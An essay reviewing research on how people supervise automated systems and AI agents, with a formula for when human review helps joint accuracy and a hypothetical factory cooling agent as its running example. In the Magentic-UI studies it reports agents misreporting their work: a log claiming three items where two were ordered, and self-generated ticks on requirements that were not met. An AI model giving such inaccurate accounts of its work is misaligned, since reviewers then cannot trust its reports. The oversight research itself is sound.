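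The evidence on side activities such as texting is weaker. In three simulator experiments, drivers took up these activities much more often with automation, but the seven experiments on real roads showed no significant difference. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies showing no effect on side activities had gone unpublished, but no such signs for studies of where drivers looked. Glancing away from the road is also not necessarily an error. The results show that people pay less attention when they supervise than when they drive, but not that their attention would keep falling if the car took over more of the driving.

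People who supervise AI agents can have the opposite problem, because they have far more to look at than they can read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code, or reviewed its work. Magentic-UI lets people edit its plan beforehand, prompts them for approval before irreversible actions and records its steps with screenshots.

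In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of recipes and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

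All three routes to error seem to occur here. Several participants reviewed only the final answer. One read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the order and believed this, although the browser showed two. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

The second study tested different summaries of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text linking its claims to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants identified it as wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked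 reasonable. They had checked whether the plan made sense, but not whether the agent had carried it out properly.

Reviewing a few plans instead of hundreds of actions may reduce approval fatigue, but it could encourage this mistake. The engineer might read that the agent compared three pressure readings and closed a valve, agree that this was sensible, and never find out that one reading was an hour old.

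Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and tested this new interface against the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The gain came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

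Participants did find errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed. The ticks came from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met got a tick too.

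Each study had 12 participants, so these numbers could change a lot in a larger sample. The studies also didn't vary the agent's autonomy. The second and third studies do show that people miss many errors even when checking is their only job. Some participants said they would make less effort in everyday use, so people may miss more errors in practice.

### Explanations and independent judgement

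Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. In one experiment, radiologists saw heatmaps that highlighted the parts of a mammogram behind the system's suggestion. The heatmaps helped when the suggestion was right but tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

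Finding the right amount of detail for explanations doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. Complex explanations added to people's mental workload in one study, while very simple ones made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations in another. A third study offered several types of explanation and found no significant improvement in how well people spotted errors. An explanation also comes from the machine, so unless people check it against something else, it gives them another reason to agree.

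Measures that make people think for themselves have worked better. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several, such as making people wait for the AI system's suggestion or make their own decision before seeing it. People relied on the system less when it was wrong under these measures than when they received simple explanations, but they found the measures more demanding and liked them less. A manufacturer that judged the cooling agent by customer satisfaction would probably drop these measures.

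Making people commit to an answer before they see the system's advice also has drawbacks. In Cabitza and colleagues' (2023) study of medical diagnosis, showing the advice first improved overall accuracy, although wrong advice then had more influence. When doctors decided first, some held on to their own judgement too firmly, while others came to trust the system too much after it had agreed with them.

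Telling people that a machine can make mistakes may be an easier alternative. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied people who used an AI system to select job applicants. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Reminding people of their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked.

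Most of this research concerns machines that only give advice, and some of the remedies become harder to use as autonomy rises. If the agent waits for the engineer, she can write down her diagnosis before she sees the agent's. If it has already closed the valve and started the backup pump, the readings have changed and she can no longer examine the fault as it was. The agent could save the original readings and ask her to diagnose a small sample of faults from them without showing her its answer. It could sample sensor faults more heavily, because it makes more mistakes on them.

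## Why joint performance does not rise in proportion to autonomy

An engineer who catches half of the cooling agent's mistakes will also sometimes replace a correct repair with a wrong one. Her review improves the result only if she fixes more repairs than she makes worse, and a short formula shows when that happens.

### A model of review

Suppose the machine is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *o* of its correct outputs. The joint result is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left its output alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

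$$\text{joint accuracy} = a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

Without a reviewer, accuracy is just *a*, so review helps only if

$$(1-a)c > a \cdot o$$

The rates in this table are invented. They are based on the assumption that the engineer looks at more repairs under consent than under veto, so she corrects more bad repairs and spoils more good ones.

| Version | Errors corrected | Correct repairs spoiled | Joint accuracy if the agent is right 92% of the time | 98% | 99% |
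|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50% | 1% | 95.1% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Veto | 20% | 0.2% | 93.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Alone | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

An agent that is right 92 percent of the time gets 80 out of 1,000 faults wrong. Under consent, the engineer corrects 40 of these and spoils about nine correct repairs. If the agent improves to 99 percent, it makes ten errors. She corrects five of them but spoils about ten correct repairs, so the factory would do better without her.

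Review neither raises nor lowers joint performance when *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *o*), which is about 98 percent for consent and 99 percent for veto. Consent gives better joint performance than veto as long as the agent is right less than about 97.4 percent of the time. The best level of autonomy therefore rises as the agent improves, even if the engineer stays the same.

Every version uses the same diagnostic software, so more autonomy changes *c* and *o* but not *a*. At 92 percent, moving from consent to full autonomy lowers accuracy by three points, so any benefit has to come from the time it saves.

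A one-point rise in the agent's accuracy raises joint accuracy by only 1 − *o* − *c* points, or 0.49 under consent. The engineer would already have corrected half of the errors that the better agent avoids.

The formula also shows that people who disagree about autonomy can each be right about different cases. Supporters of delegation assume a good agent and a reviewer who catches little, like Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If a reviewer corrects only that share of errors and the agent is right 99 percent of the time, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1.4 in 1,000 correct outputs. Those who favor an intermediate level of autonomy are thinking of an agent that errs more often and a person involved enough to notice its mistakes.

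The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when *a* suddenly falls. If the agent stops completely, *a* is zero and joint accuracy equals *c*, which now measures how well the engineer does the job herself. If *c* and *o* depend mostly on her expertise and her displays, the level of autonomy will predict little, as Jamieson and Skraaning argue. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler identified 24 factors that influence joint performance in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, and many of these factors influence each other.

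### When failures cost more than successes save

The formula treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that autonomy gains *g* on each routine case and loses *l* more on each failure, and that a share *p* of cases are failures. Autonomy pays while (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, which means

$$p < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If autonomy saves one minute on each routine fault but adds 50 minutes on each failure, it saves time overall only when failures make up less than 1/51 of cases, or about 2 percent. An agent that is right 97 percent of the time would therefore lose time here by working alone, even though that accuracy may sound high enough.

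A review that lowers accuracy can also be justified if some mistakes do much more harm than others. When the agent is 99 percent accurate, the engineer corrects five errors in 1,000 repairs and rejects ten correct repairs. Suppose that a wrong repair does 50 times as much harm as a delay, and that her mistakes only delay good repairs. Her review then prevents 250 units of harm and causes ten. But if she replaces good repairs with bad ones, her mistakes are as harmful as the agent's, and the review does more harm than good. Letting a reviewer block an action may therefore be safer than letting her rewrite it.

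### Comparing people, machines and combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

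| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks with a choice between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The results differed depending on whether the person or the AI was better alone. This fits the formula, since a person reviewing a more accurate AI has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

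Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier study. The AI system alone was right 73 percent of the time in both. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55 percent alone to 69 percent with the AI system, and their accuracy at classifying birds rose from 81 percent to 90 percent.

The AI system misjudged 27 out of 100 hotel reviews, and people using it misjudged 31. If people corrected eight of its errors, for example, they must also have changed 12 of its correct answers to wrong ones. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

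This meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because most of its AI systems were older and not generative. It also provides little evidence about autonomy, because in more than 95 percent of the systems the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which left open whether newer systems would do better.

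The same researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the loss was smaller (−0.20) but still significant. The result is therefore not limited to older AI, although the comparison with the better partner uses only 54 experiments.

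In the newer studies, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result is plausible, though, because if the engineer handles sensor faults and the agent handles valve faults, neither can spoil the other's work.

The baseline in both analyses is also somewhat demanding, because a manager often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better. And choosing the higher of two measured averages tends to overstate how good that partner is, because part of its lead may be luck.

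Conversation with an AI system may work better than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 percent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 percent. People working with GPT-4o did better than either, with an estimated gain of 24 points over people alone. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 39 percent right alone, added 16 points. People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

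In a second dataset, 1,621 people worked alone or received written advice they could not discuss. On every question the AI system got wrong, those with advice did worse than those without. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence for the value of dialogue, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems. Both language models were much weaker than current ones, and dialogue can add little when a model already gets 99 percent of the answers right.

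### When people edit an agent's plan

In most of these experiments, the AI system could not act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an agent that carried out everyday tasks, such as payments and bookings, in a simulation. The agent, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action.

The experiment divided 248 people into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A second could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone did the same six tasks. The agent's initial plan was faulty in the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and correct in the other three.

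The table shows how often the final result was right.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
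| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Letting people edit the plan or supervise its execution had no significant effect on average, but both mattered in particular tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Only people who could edit the plan had a chance to split the step, and few did. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the execution could correct this.

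In the alarm task, the agent alone set the alarms correctly 95 percent of the time, while people who edited only the plan got 75 percent. They must have spoiled at least about a fifth of the results that the agent would have got right. As the formula predicts, the same editing tools hurt in this task but helped in the currency task, where the agent always failed on its own and people had no correct results to spoil.

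Participants often failed to notice faulty plans. In the three tasks with faulty plans, between 79 and 97 percent of the people who couldn't edit them said they trusted the plan to give the right result. He et al. think the plans misled people because they looked plausible, with clear steps that covered most of the request. Editing a plan didn't significantly improve the match between trust and plan quality in any task, and in the alarm task it made the match worse.

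However, this measure of calibrated trust is questionable, because a person can judge a plan correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do with it. The measure counts everyone who trusted a faulty plan as mistaken, although the credit card plan led to the right result 78 percent of the time without user involvement. It counts people who trusted the trip plan as well calibrated, although the agent alone got the trip wrong 94 percent of the time.

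Involvement also increased participants' mental load, and those who edited plans or supervised the execution were less confident in that stage of the work. He and colleagues found that supervising the execution brought more consistent benefits than editing the plan, which gives some reason to doubt that people should settle the plan and leave the steps to the agent. However, supervising the execution had a significant benefit only in the trip task.

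GPT-3.5 Turbo is also far behind current models. A better agent would probably make fewer mistakes carrying out a good plan, leaving people less to correct, but its faulty plans might look even more convincing.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in an experiment where 233 people checked claims with the help of an AI system. Working through the AI's intermediate steps helped people when its advice was misleading, but did not improve their results overall. When the researchers also asked people to judge how useful each supporting document was, the results got worse, perhaps because the extra work overloaded them.

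### Poor overrides and shared errors

So far *c* and *o* have been fixed, but they depend on which outputs a person overrides. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, interviewed Alex Moehring, an economist who had studied fact-checkers and radiologists working with AI. The fact-checkers saw the AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the system was very confident, they did worse than the system alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95 percent. Moehring attributes this mainly to people overrating their own information.

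A few bad overrides are enough to make a person and an AI system less accurate together than the AI alone. Suppose the AI judges 95 of 100 statements correctly and the person reverses ten of its verdicts at random. On average, the person spoils 9.5 correct verdicts and fixes 0.5 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 95 to 86 percent.

More than 225 radiologists took part in the other experiment. The AI system alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but its help did not make them more accurate on average. It improved their accuracy when the system was confident and reduced it when the system was uncertain. The radiologists moved towards the system's estimates, but Moehring found that they gave those estimates too little weight.

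They also treated the system's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The engineer in the factory could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she starts at even odds that a valve is stuck, and a gauge reading raises the probability to 80 percent. The agent then also reports 80 percent. If the agent used separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94 percent. If it read the same gauge, its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80 percent.

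Shared evidence also limits how many errors a reviewer can correct. Suppose the engineer gets 80 percent of diagnoses right when she works alone. If her mistakes had nothing to do with the agent's, she could correct up to 80 percent of its errors. But if most of its errors come from a faulty sensor that she also relies on, she will usually be wrong when the agent is. The factory could help by giving her a gauge that the agent doesn't use. Moehring similarly suggests that developers could train AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using.

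### The time that supervision takes

Even a reviewer who overrides well takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI system's drafts. If a draft contains an error, the worker needs *k* minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to repair it. An error that gets through costs *L* minutes later on. Under the model's assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above

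$$q^* = \frac{k}{L-R}$$

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through. The threshold is then about 0.85 percent. The worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 percent of drafts are faulty, and for about four minutes if 2 percent are. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error.

In this model, the worker responds to better drafts by checking less, so a better AI system makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody should check it. The exact result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time spent checking, but the general point is plausible and gives a reason for *c* to fall as the system improves, even for a careful worker.

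Workers who trust the system too much can look more productive than they are. When errors are common enough, workers who underestimate the error rate tenfold save about 12 minutes of working time per draft but lose about 33 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the errors they missed.

Checking also limits how much faster the work can get. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the GDPval paper put the speedup for GPT-5 at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed every output and redone the failures. Review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6 times, however good the outputs were. Current models are better than GPT-5, but that cap won't rise unless people review faster or review less.

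Two agents with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, and the second needed 29.6 percent. One possible reason is that the second system gave better signals about which cases needed a person. The figures come from *READY or Not* (2026), which assumes a success rate for human reviewers instead of measuring it, so real reviewers might have to check more.

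Spending time on a check doesn't guarantee that the check can find the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in ways that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot between tasks.

### When more autonomy raises output

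More autonomy can still improve the joint result considerably. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot solved programming tasks with Copilot and with OpenHands, a more autonomous agent. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, while OpenHands could edit files, run programs and fix its own errors. The students had 40 minutes with each tool.

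Participants solved 60 percent of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25 percent with Copilot, a significant difference. Those who succeeded spent an average of 12.5 minutes with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot. Much of the saving came from routine work, such as installing the software the code needed.

Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents did not solve alone. Under the formula, such tasks favour human involvement most, because there are few correct results to spoil. The participants probably contributed a lot, since they tested the code and told the agent what was still wrong.

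The comparison doesn't isolate autonomy, because OpenHands could also do things that Copilot could not, such as browse the web. The time figures exclude the time when the agent was working. With that included, the total for OpenHands was 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind OpenHands. Participants tended to understand Copilot's output better, although this difference was not quite significant (p = .07). Poorer understanding might not affect a 40-minute task, but it could cause problems later when someone has to change the code.

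Larger gains at one stage of the work may also shrink before they reach the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. The first completed lines of code as developers typed, the second worked alongside them as an agent, and the third could complete a task alone. Developers who adopted the first recorded about 40 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). The increase was 140 percent with the first two and 180 percent with all three, but the same developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

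Demirer and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck. Before a release, someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, so neither replaces the other well.

Suppose a 1 percent increase in code raises output at the next stage by about 0.5 percent. Without extra human effort, doubling the code would then raise that output by about 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only about 26 percent.

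The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the gains may reflect projects they were about to start anyway. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching them with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The bottleneck is an inference from the pattern of gains, and releases might also lag behind code because large projects take time to finish.

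Gains at the middle stages can still be substantial. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article on the website of the coding tool Cursor, describes a University of Chicago study in which companies using Cursor merged 39 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) after its agent became the default. LeadDev reports that developers did not later fix or reverse changes at a higher rate. This is evidence that people had not simply stopped checking, but the number of merged changes does not show how much of the work reached a product that people use.

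### Fading skill

Skill can decline slowly enough that nobody notices. Suppose the engineer starts out correcting half of the agent's errors and spoiling 1 percent of its correct repairs. After several years with little practice, she corrects 20 percent and spoils 3 percent, a change that an audit in her first year would not have revealed. If the agent is still right 92 percent of the time, joint accuracy falls from 95.1 to 90.8 percent, which is lower than the agent's accuracy without review.

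Takeovers would also get slower. If a failure now adds 100 minutes instead of 50, and autonomy still saves one minute on a routine fault, autonomy saves time overall only when the failure rate is below about 1 percent, rather than about 2 percent. The factory could start losing time under autonomy that used to save it time, even though the agent hasn't changed.

There is little direct evidence about how quickly people lose skills when they work with AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 estimates don't establish how such work affects skill retention. The average gains in their analysis could therefore overstate the long-term benefit if people's skills decline, or understate it if people learn from the AI.

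*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers be able to do the task unaided and stay in practice through scheduled work without the machine. It also recommends planting faults and measuring how many reviewers catch unaided. That would give the factory an estimate of *c* and show whether it was falling. To estimate *o*, the factory would also have to record how often the engineer rejects correct repairs.

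Practice also takes time. Suppose the engineer repairs one fault in 20 by hand, which takes ten minutes longer than leaving it to the agent. This adds an average of half a minute per fault. If the agent breaks down on one fault in 100, the practice saves time overall only if it shortens each takeover by more than 50 minutes.
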